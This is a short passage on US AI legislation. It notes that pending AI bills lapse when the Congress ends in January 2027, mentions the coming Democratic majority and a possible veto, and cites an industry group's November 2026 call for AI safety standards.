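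None of these proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats take over the majority that month, but Trump could still veto whatever the new Congress passes. In November 2026, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).
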